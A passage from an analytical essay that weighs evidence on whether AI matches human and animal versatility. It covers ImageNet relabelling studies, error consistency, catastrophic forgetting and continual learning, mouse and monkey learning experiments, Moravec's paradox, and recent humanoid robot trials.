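Another part of the fall came from marking valid answers wrong. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, had people relabel the new ImageNet test and found that 48 per cent of its pictures had at least two valid labels. Beyer, Hénaff, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2020) had earlier relabelled the old test and found multiple valid labels for only about 16 per cent. A program that names the keyboard in a picture officially labelled "desk" loses a mark, and this would happen more often on the new test.

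Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, rescored 315 models with both sets of new labels. The models lost 6 to 14 points on the official labels. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one. They lost 0 to 6 points when scored on whether their top answers included all the valid labels, with equal weight given to the groups of pictures with one label, two labels and so on.

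These figures probably understate the gap. Annotators chose from 20 suggested labels per picture for the new test, but from only eight for the old one. Having more suggestions leads annotators to find more valid labels, which makes it easier for a model to be right on the new test. Shankar and colleagues had the same three people relabel pictures from both tests under the same rules, and the models they tested still scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new test. This comparison is fairer, but it covers only models from before mid-2020, and some later ones may do better.

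Shankar and colleagues' labellers, by contrast, did about equally well on the old and new pictures.

| | Old test | New test | Old test, objects only | New test, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
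| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

Each person's scores on the two tests were within one point of each other. The best model, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, dropped almost six points. Five labellers is a small group, and three of them had reviewed the same pictures six months earlier. The other two, including D, had never seen the pictures, and their scores also barely changed.

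This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues, even though people would be expected to do worse on harder pictures too, because the two studies measured different kinds of difficulty. Selection frequency depends on workers who glance over a grid of 48 pictures and tick the ones that fit. Shankar's labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture and had a guide to consult. A photograph can be less obvious at a glance and still contain everything a careful person needs to name it. Taori and colleagues argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that an ideal program should therefore show no substantial gap between the tests. On that view, the harder pictures explain why the models' scores fell, but the drop is still a shortcoming of the models.

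So people had a real advantage in 2020, but it was a few points, not the 11 to 14 that made the paper famous. Hyvärinen uses the result to support a claim about versatility, but it is weak evidence for that however large the fall, because both tests use the same thousand labels and the same sort of photograph. The replication showed that networks were less steady than people at one task when the pictures changed slightly.

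### The mistakes that remain

As networks improved, their errors became harder to tell apart from errors in the test. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes that one network made on 20,000 pictures. The panel decided that 298 of them, or 44 per cent, were correct answers, unclear cases or the result of a bad label. One picture of an unbaked bagel was officially labelled “dough”, and the network had answered “bagel”.

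About 40 per cent of the 378 real mistakes would be obvious to a person familiar with the categories. The network labelled another picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle, and it labelled a picture "dishwasher" when there was no dishwasher in it. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training pictures most similar to that one, and eight showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. The network had apparently learned what tends to surround a dishwasher as well as what one looks like. Its average was higher than the best human labeller's, but that person would be unlikely to make this kind of mistake.

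The official labels have become a poor guide to the errors that remain. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete relabelling of the old ImageNet test, in which 11.1 per cent of the original labels turned out to be wrong. Someone who named every picture correctly would score about 89 per cent against the original labels. Several networks score above 90, so if the relabelling is right, they must be reproducing some of the original labellers' mistakes. Beyer and colleagues had already found in 2020 that recent gains shrank substantially when they scored networks on fresh labels.

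Wrong labels also make the pictures that every model fails a less reliable guide to what machines can't see. Guo collected 1,892 pictures that 66 networks all missed. Among those the relabelling could decide, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Many of the rest showed several objects. Only about one in nine was a correctly labelled picture of a single object for which no network named anything present. A benchmark made from such pictures can make machines seem much worse at seeing than they are, unless people check each picture, as Vasudevan's panel did.

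### Sketches, silhouettes and noise

The rebuilt ImageNet is a mild test of flexibility because its pictures are so similar to the old ones. People can also recognise a cat from a few pencil lines or through a dirty window. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people and machines on 17 out-of-distribution datasets, whose pictures differ systematically from the photographs in ImageNet. Five used sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and pictures whose shapes and textures conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The other twelve used photographs degraded to varying degrees, for example with blur or random noise.

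Geirhos and colleagues showed 90 people the same pictures they gave to 52 models. In a total of 85,120 trials, the people sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image that cut short any further visual processing. Most of the networks process a picture in a single forward pass, so the researchers considered a person's first impression the fair comparison. The test therefore leaves out whatever people gain by looking again.

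The best models matched or beat people on most of the datasets. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard networks trained on about a million ImageNet pictures generalised poorly, while similar networks trained on 14 million, 300 million or 940 million pictures came close to human accuracy or passed it. This is evidence against the view that networks inevitably fail on input from a new source. However, these models may not cope with novelty as people do. Hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet probably include plenty of drawings and bad photographs, so a sketch may have been out-of-distribution for the networks trained on less data but fairly ordinary for those trained on more.

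### Whether machines and people make the same mistakes

Two observers can have equal scores and still see quite differently, if they fail on different pictures. Counting how often they agree isn't enough to reveal this. Suppose a person and a machine each get 95 per cent of pictures right, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, so they will agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance.

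Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a measure called error consistency, which subtracts this chance agreement and rescales the result:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, each observer gets 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong. The score depends on how many of the same pictures they get wrong.

| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
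|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | −0.05 |
| 2.5 (the average by chance) | 90.5% | 0 |
| 25 | 95.0% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 |

Agreement is at least 90 per cent in every row, so raw agreement of 90 per cent would be almost no evidence of whether the two see alike.

Geirhos and colleagues found a substantial gap between people and machines on this measure, even where accuracy was equal. Most models, including those trained in quite different ways, made errors similar to one another's but unlike people's. More training data brought the models' errors closer to people's on some datasets but not all. When texture conflicted with shape, models also relied on texture more than people did.

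A machine can see well without making the same mistakes as people. But when its mistakes differ from ours, we can infer less from its successes about what else it can do, as with DALL-E 2, which miscounted fingers.

### Models that learn from pictures and words

Many newer models learn from both pictures and text. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues compared these vision-language models with networks that learn from pictures alone, using the data that Geirhos and colleagues had collected. They noticed that earlier comparisons had grouped together distortions of very different severity. People may have little difficulty recognising pictures at one level of blur, but be unable to recognise anything at the next.

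Xu and colleagues instead graded each distortion by how much it hurt human accuracy. They converted accuracy to log odds, which spread out scores near 100 per cent, and divided the fall in log odds by the normal spread among people looking at clear pictures. For example, if accuracy drops from 95 to 80 per cent, the log odds drop from 2.94 to 1.39. With a spread of 0.5, accuracy is then about three spreads below normal. They used this measure to sort the pictures into four groups: about as easy as clear ones, moderately hard, very hard, and so degraded that people only guessed. Guesses reveal little about human vision, so the comparison concentrates on the moderately hard and very hard pictures.

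Vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors in both of these groups. For several models, when the model and a person both got a moderately hard picture wrong, they chose the same wrong answer nearly as often as two people did. But people still agreed with one another about which pictures were difficult more than any model agreed with them. The models were usually better at recognising clear pictures, but people were often better at recognising heavily blurred ones.

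### What a naming test leaves out

In all these experiments, the task is to name something in a still picture from a list of either 1,000 categories or 16. People use their eyes for far more, such as counting the cups on a table, seeing that one is about to fall, following a ball behind a parked car, and telling from a glance across a restaurant that two people are arguing. A network with one output for each ImageNet category cannot answer questions about any of this, because it has no way to receive the question or express the answer. Hyvärinen's footnote is therefore right about such networks, which would lack the range of human vision even if they labelled every photograph perfectly.

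Hyvärinen's other reason for doubt, that networks struggle when a scene contains many objects, can be tested. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted between two and nine of them on a black background, so that a network could not guess an object from its usual surroundings. Although the networks had trained with only one label per picture, many ranked several of the objects among their top answers, and the best scored 74.5 per cent. That is better than Hyvärinen's argument would suggest. However, the test was in some ways easier than recognising objects in a real scene, because the researchers took as many answers from each network as there were labels to find, and no object overlapped or hid another.

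A model that answers questions in words about any picture or video can at least attempt all of these tasks, so researchers can test its range directly. They can learn little about that range from the ImageNet results, which don't involve counting, movement or relations between people, so a model could name objects better than any human labeller and still miscount them.

Hyvärinen's statement that computers are “nowhere near human performance in visual processing” is therefore no longer true of recognising objects in photographs, where the best networks have matched or beaten trained people since about 2022. The footnote's narrower point, that success at this task doesn't show that a machine has the rest of human vision, still holds. But to show that today's broader models lack those other abilities, a sceptic would need evidence that they fail at ordinary visual tasks people do easily, which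 a 2019 paper about photograph labels can't provide.

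## Can machines learn on the job and reuse skills as animals do?

Among computational neuroscientists who doubt that machines are close to human versatility, the strongest argument now concerns learning. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) make it in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which followed an August 2025 workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation for about seventy researchers and programme managers. They describe three gaps between AI and animals: AI cannot interact with the physical world, its learning is limited and leaves it brittle, and it uses far too much data and energy. They think just building larger versions of present systems is unlikely to close any of these gaps.

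A physician improves with every patient, but a self-driving car learns nothing from an unusual junction. A program that reads medical scans does worse at a second hospital with different scanners and patients, and cannot correct itself. Someone who has never done any plumbing knows it, whereas a language model with little training data on a topic may make up a fluent answer.

Zador and colleagues accept that language models have become impressively robust within language, and their examples of brittleness come mostly from cars, robots and factories. But they also complain that models generally stop learning when training ends, which applies to general-purpose models as much as to narrow ones.

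### How a new task overwrites an old one

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after its release, but a neural network that trains on one task and then on another often loses its skill at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have struggled with it since the 1980s.

A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. The network takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

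answer = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂.

In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the correct answer is 2. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct answer is 3. Suppose that training on A has left both weights at 1, which gives the correct answer for A. The same weights give 1 for B, which is too low, so training on B raises w₁ to 3. w₂ stays at 1 because the second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the answer. The network now gets B right but answers 4 on A instead of 2.

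Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone can't reach them, because the error on B doesn't depend on w₂.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A, then B with a penalty for changing the weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A, then B mixed with examples of A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

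The last two rows of the table show simple versions of remedies that researchers use. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) sorts the remedies into four groups. The first penalises large changes to the weights. In the table this leaves both tasks half-learned, but a network with billions of weights has more room for both, and the penalty can apply mainly to the weights that matter most to the old task. The second, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. The third freezes part of the network or gives different tasks different parts of it. The fourth resets units that have stopped contributing, so that the network can keep learning.

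Durstewitz and colleagues say these methods reduce forgetting, and some nearly eliminate it. But most still adjust the weights in small steps over many examples, so learning is still slow.

### Why companies keep the weights fixed

Retraining a large model on everything each time new data arrive would cost too much, and training it only on the new data risks making it forget what it learned before. A model can lose good behaviour as well as knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that a chat model trained on a series of new tasks can get worse at following instructions and staying within its safety rules. Developers also have reason to be cautious because many users share one set of weights, so a lesson from one person's conversation would change the model for everybody.

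Companies update their AI products, but engineers decide when and how. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticize this dependence on engineers in a March 2026 paper, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. When conditions change, experts have to collect new data, design the training and rebuild the model, whereas a toddler adjusts at once when something doesn't work.

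### How brains may avoid the problem

According to the leading theory, brains avoid catastrophic forgetting by using a fast memory and a slow one. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records single episodes after one or a few exposures. It stores each episode as its own sparse pattern of active cells, which limits interference between memories. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays the day's patterns at high speed, and the neocortex gradually combines them with what it has already learned. Engineers borrowed the idea of replay from this research.

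Brains also regulate when they learn. Chemicals called neuromodulators act across wide areas of the brain and alter how readily connections change. Dopamine, for example, signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, and noradrenaline signals novelty. According to Zador and colleagues, training algorithms have nothing as finely tuned.

*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. Mutant mice that lacked both the neocortex and the hippocampus still learned a complex route within hours, applied what they had learned to similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. They were slower than normal mice mainly because they explored less efficiently. Other parts of the brain may contain their own fast and slow memories, and a maze is only one kind of task. But engineers who copy the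 hippocampus and neocortex may not be copying what makes a mouse learn quickly.

### Mice that learn a maze in one night

The standard evidence for that quickness is *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left it alone for seven hours. The maze branched six times and had 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end supplied drops of water. A direct run to it took six correct decisions with three options each (left, right or back), so a mouse choosing at random would make one about once in 729 attempts.

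All ten mice found the water within about 33 minutes. After they had collected about ten drops, their rate of wrong turns had fallen by almost two-thirds, and late in the night about three-quarters of their trips to the water were perfect. Five of the ten improved in sudden steps. After knowing where the water was for half an hour, one mouse abruptly began making long, direct runs from distant parts of the maze five times as often as before. To test whether the mice were just following a scent trail, Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze 180 degrees for four trained mice. Three still went to the water before visiting the place where a trail would have led.

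In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2024), the neuroscientist Mackenzie Mathis uses this study as a model of what AI lacks, and repeats its estimate that the mice learned 1,000 times faster than in standard laboratory tasks. The estimate compares mice only with other mice. In the standard tasks, an animal learns an arbitrary rule, such as licking to one side when it sees a certain pattern. This typically takes weeks and thousands of trials, and monkeys can need months. A maze of tunnels suits mice because they are burrowing animals. Animals too can learn slowly when a task is unlike anything they evolved or grew up to do.

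Mathis also describes better evidence of transfer, from El-Gaby and colleagues. Their mice collected rewards by visiting four places on a small grid in a repeating order. The places changed from task to task, but there were always four, visited in a loop. The mice improved faster on the last five tasks than on the first five, and with enough experience could work out part of a new loop on the first trial, so they had evidently learned something about loops in general.

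### When the rules change without warning

In another common experiment, an animal learns one rule, such as responding to an object's shape, and then the experimenter starts rewarding a different one without signaling the change. Durstewitz and colleagues report that animals often need only a few trials to adjust, even to a rule they haven't met before. Their performance tends to jump instead of climbing gradually, and activity across many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, shifts abruptly at about the same time. If the experimenter stops rewarding a response, the animal suppresses the response but doesn't erase it, and it quickly returns when the rewards do.

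Not all of this distinguishes brains from machines. Durstewitz and colleagues point out that some artificial networks also show sudden jumps while training in small steps. Laboratory animals have usually trained on parts of the task in several stages before these tests, so the few trials in which they learn a new rule are not their only preparation.

### Monkeys that reuse parts of a task

An animal that already knows the parts of a task may only need to combine them. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for this in two macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw a coloured shape and answered by looking towards one of four corners of the screen. They switched between three tasks, one of which combined the colour judgement from another with the eye movements from the third.

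| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Like a bunny or like a T | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour | Red or green | Upper right or lower left |
| Combined | Green or red | Upper left or lower right |

The researchers recorded from neurons in five brain regions. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on neural activity from the colour task to tell whether the monkey was seeing red or green. In part of the prefrontal cortex, the same classifier also worked during the combined task, even though the monkey was making different eye movements. Similarly, a classifier for eye movements trained on the shape task also worked during the combined task. During the combined task, the shared colour signal appeared first, and the shared movement signal followed about 60 milliseconds later. So the brain seems to have built the combined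 task from parts it also used in the other two.

ScienceAlert quotes Timothy Buschman, whose laboratory ran the study, as saying that AI models can be superhuman at individual tasks but "struggle to learn and perform many different tasks". General-purpose models now perform a great many tasks, so his claim about performance looks out of date, but his claim that models struggle to learn tasks one after another is more accurate.

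The experiment gives the contrast little support. Tafazoli and colleagues say that artificial networks trained on several tasks were already known to reuse components, but that it was an open question whether brains do too. They found that the monkeys' brains do. The monkeys had also practised for months, and only had to work out which of three familiar tasks was in force. Even that was slow when the eye movements did not indicate the task. In the shape task, the monkeys were right 47 per cent of the time around the 15th trial after a switch and 71 per cent around the 75th. The team leaves to future work the question of whether shared parts help a monkey learn a new task.

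*Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which volunteers could correctly follow instructions that combined familiar rules, objects and responses in new ways on the first trial. A language model can often do something similar with written instructions, as with the invented word "equiantonyms", so a fair comparison has to include what models learn without changes to their weights.

### A child's words and a model's text

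In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador cites estimates that models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were trained on dozens of terabytes of text. He says this is many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak.

If a child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, which is over two hours of steady talk, they will have heard 73 million words by the age of ten. At six characters per word, that is about 0.44 gigabytes of text. A model trained on 24 terabytes of text would have had about 55,000 times as much, and still over 5,000 times as much if the child heard ten times as many words. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates a larger gap in his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, putting models at a millionth of human sample efficiency during training.

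Sample efficiency means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so an exact ratio would require a child and a model with the same skills, and no such pair exists. GPT-4 could answer questions about law and medicine in many languages, which no ten-year-old can do. Word counts also leave out the ten years the child has spent looking, touching and moving. The gap is certainly large, but no single number for it is a measurement.

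Defenders of AI reply that children don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and a model's training may be more like evolution than like childhood. In Chollet's terms, a newborn has strong priors, so it needs less experience.

Zador agrees about evolution but draws a different lesson. Everything a child inherits through its genes has to pass through what he calls a “genomic bottleneck”. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold no more than about 750 megabytes. That is roughly one part in 32,000 of our 24 terabytes, and some of it is needed to build the rest of the body. Evolution must therefore have given children compact rules for growing a brain that learns well, rather than a large store of knowledge. Zador and colleagues suggest that engineers look for similar rules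 instead of starting each network with random weights. So the evolutionary reply is only partial. It explains why children need so little data, but it also suggests that a much better starting point than random weights could fit in a small file.

### Energy

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in that time.

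But a company trains a model once for all its users. Divided among 100 million users, the energy for the same training run comes to half a kilowatt-hour each, enough to power a brain for 25 hours. Running the model also takes energy, and Zador estimates in The Transmitter that a conversation with ChatGPT draws at least 100 times the power of a brain. If the ratio were exactly 100, the machine would use less energy than the brain on any job it finished more than 100 times faster, such as writing in 30 seconds what takes a person an hour.

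High energy use limits who can afford to train such models and where they can run, especially on battery-powered robots, but it isn't evidence that a model lacks versatility. Data efficiency matters more for versatility, because an unfamiliar task usually comes with few examples.

### Learning without changing the weights

Patel's essay gives the optimists' answer to both the data problem and the fixed weights. They argue that a model needs to be trained only once, so what matters is how quickly it learns within a session. In-context learning already lets it pick up a task from a few examples. New employees often need six months to become useful, and the optimists suggest that a model might keep six months of experience in its context window, the text it can take in at once.

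According to Zador and colleagues, context windows have grown from thousands to millions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words a day for 125 working days takes in 2.5 million words, or a little over 3 million tokens at the usual rate for English. That amount is no longer unrealistic for a context window. But video fills the window much faster than text, and a model must also make good use of what the window contains.

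Durstewitz and colleagues think in-context learning is limited because it mostly recombines functions from training, so a model will still struggle with anything its training data didn't prepare it for. They may be right about the mechanism, which researchers don't yet understand well. However, Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that brains are flexible because they recombine familiar parts. If this counts as flexibility in a monkey, it should also count in a language model, and the two should be compared by how wide a range of parts each can draw on.

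The more serious weakness is that what the model learns doesn't last. Its context window is empty at the start of each new session, and looking up a document doesn't change the model. Zador and colleagues say such tools “simulate memory without implementing learning”. Companies have responded by giving models lasting memory. The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said in October 2026 that the company's Muse Wonder model can carry information across “days, weeks, months”.

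Whether stored notes count as learning is partly a matter of definition, so it is more useful to ask whether they make a system better at its job. Notes work well for a client's preferences or the steps of an office procedure. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the violin.

### Tests of learning over time

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same tests, mainly using Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a written playbook, while others retrained the weights or compressed past text.

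The first test had three unrelated tasks in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. One method of rewriting the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. So a system can forget even when its weights never change, because new instructions can displace old ones. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

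The same method did badly at updating facts. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and on facts that had stayed the same. Under self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the instructions worked best for the new facts, but the score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A reinforcement-learning method learned some new facts without a matching loss of old ones, but it failed at predicting share prices from company reports, where luck makes the rewards unreliable.

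In a more practical test, models did jobs in an imitation of Gmail where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step jobs from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. This was a gain from experience without any change to the model's weights, but success on ten-step jobs was close to zero with or without the playbook. Larger models, or models that reason at length, may do better on all of these tests.

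Developers have reduced forgetting most clearly in bulk training. Hou and colleagues describe how Ibrahim and colleagues trained models with up to 10 billion weights on a large new body of text with almost no loss of performance on the old text. Ibrahim's team mixed a small amount of the old text with the new and adjusted the size of the training steps. Hou and colleagues also report that models forget less when they train on their own attempts than on examples from elsewhere. Some apparent forgetting is recoverable because the model retains the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task, much like an animal that has suppressed a habit.

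These methods still depend on engineers who choose the data and run the training. A mouse in the maze turns about ten rewards into a lasting skill without supervision, which is harder to reproduce. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes divided opinion at the start of 2026. Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw continual learning as a major obstacle, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be “solved in a satisfying way” within the year. In the tests published that July, every method that did well at one kind of change did poorly at another.

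## How much of the gap lies in acting in the physical world?

The mice in Rosenberg's maze had to run, turn corners and drink in the dark. Every healthy mouse can do these things, so the researchers could take them for granted, but people who build robots can't. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* quotes this remark, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

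In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues say they think the paradox still holds. They point out that AI can pass medical licensing exams, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture, and that no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Old abilities and new ones

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for more than 500 million years, and natural selection has refined the machinery so well that we don't notice it working. Moravec called abstract thought “a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old”. On those figures, seeing and moving have been evolving for at least 5,000 times as long as reasoning. Long multiplication needs little machinery, but it feels harder than catching a ball because our brains have much less machinery for it.

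If this is right, machines should match people at the newest abilities first and the oldest last. The record is mixed.

| Ability | Rough age | When machines matched or beat people |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,500 years | 1997 |
| Recognising objects by sight | Hundreds of millions of years | 2015 by ImageNet's published human error rate, about 2022 against the best trained labeller (photographs only) |
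| Proving theorems at olympiad level | 2,500 years | 2025 |
| Running | Hundreds of millions of years | 2026 |
| Handling whatever is lying about a house | Tens of millions of years, for grasping hands | Not yet |

Chess fits the theory that older skills are harder for machines, but networks could name the objects in photographs before they could win an olympiad medal. Robots have also mastered running sooner than grasping, although running is a far older skill. Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that in April a humanoid won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing, finishing faster than the human record. That summer another ran 100 metres in under nine seconds.

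How clearly people can define a task, and how easily a machine can practise it, seem to matter at least as much as age. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, notes that a running track is predictable and the finish line doesn't change shape, whereas a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve under another garment, and lifting one corner moves the rest. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Acrobatics can be manageable, while picking up a can of Coke may be very difficult.

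The paradox partly reflects which examples people choose. Telling day from night is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but people rarely cite such cases because they aren't surprising.

The Transmitter's essay predicted that agency, the pursuit of goals over long periods without supervision, would be the next ability to prove harder than it looks. It expressed doubt that an agent built on a language model could even submit a grant application through a US government website. But Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes OpenAI's September 2026 videos of Astra working through the Texas motor vehicle department's website. A company's demonstration doesn't prove reliability, but machines have improved much faster at everyday tasks on a screen than at those in a kitchen. How old agency is can't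 explain that difference, because both kinds of task require agency.

### Copying an animal first

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) bases a research plan on Moravec's explanation. The group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers behind it included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks. They argue that the circuits animals use to sense and move already contain the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations. In their view, abstract thought evolved late and depends on those circuits. They conclude that most of the work of building general AI is matching what animals can do, and that the step from there to human intelligence should be considerably smaller.

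They propose to measure progress with an "embodied Turing test". In the original test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

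To run the test in simulation, researchers would first film real animals in three dimensions and compile an ethogram, a catalogue of the species' behaviours. They would then build a virtual body from measurements of the animal's skeleton, muscles, tendons and paws, and place it in a physics simulator under the AI system's control. Finally, they would compare its behaviour with the recordings. The tests would start with worms and flies, then move to fish, rodents and eventually primates. Early tests would require little more than moving towards food and away from threats. Later ones would add finding the way back to a place, or weighing a reward against a danger. Zador and Escola's group expected that a system that passed for one species might adapt fairly easily to others, including humans.

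The pass mark is odd because a robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail. The test measures whether a machine is like a beaver, not whether it builds dams well.

Since 2023, language models have proved new theorems without first matching a mouse at any physical task. This weakens the neuroscientists' argument, since a machine can evidently reason without a sensorimotor foundation of its own. The models plausibly draw on human physical experience through the text they train on, but that would still mean a machine can get much of the benefit second-hand. The neuroscientists' warning that fluent language would not bring animal-level movement with it has held up better.

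### Whether the body and its controller must fit each other

Zador and colleagues blame part of the lag on how engineers build robots. Brains evolved together with the bodies they control. An owl locates a sound by the tiny difference between the times it reaches each ear, and the owl's brain is calibrated to the shape of its head. Tendons store and release energy like springs, so the nervous system has less to do. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Most robots are rigid because rigid parts are easier to model mathematically. Separate teams usually design a robot's body and its controller. They argue that robots built this way repeat precise movements well but cope badly with new objects.

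Fung gives some support to the view that part of the gap lies in acting in the physical world. A fixed arm can reach across a table without risk of falling, but a humanoid may have to shift its hips, legs and feet to make the same reach. One robot can pass on to another what a well-folded shirt looks like, but the second still has to work out how to fold one with its own joints and hands.

Other evidence suggests that a model doesn't have to be closely matched to one robot's body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that the company's robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, can be adapted to any two-armed robot in a few hours.

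In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, apparently under remote control by people. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend a bar but the software wasn't. The operators managed the task even though human brains didn't evolve to control an Optimus. Designing body and controller together may well make movement more efficient and precise, but for jobs like this the larger shortfall is in the controller.

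### Car parts

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, along with a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts on working production lines and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. DeepMind describes the trial as a pilot.

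This is harder than what most factory robots do. Epoch AI, a research group, says the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted routines or a human operator. But a 96 per cent success rate is still low for a production line. If the rate applied to each bracket independently, a robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only 66 per cent of the time (0.96 to the tenth power).

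UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the remaining gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. Her remark is more informative about versatility than the 96 per cent, because if accuracy at one job reduces breadth, a record at packing brackets can't simply be added to a record at something else.

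The company also tried the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. The tasks cover a wide range of skills, but these figures do not show how often the model succeeded, since a 100 per cent improvement could mean going from 20 to 40 per cent or from 45 to 90.

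### Other people's houses

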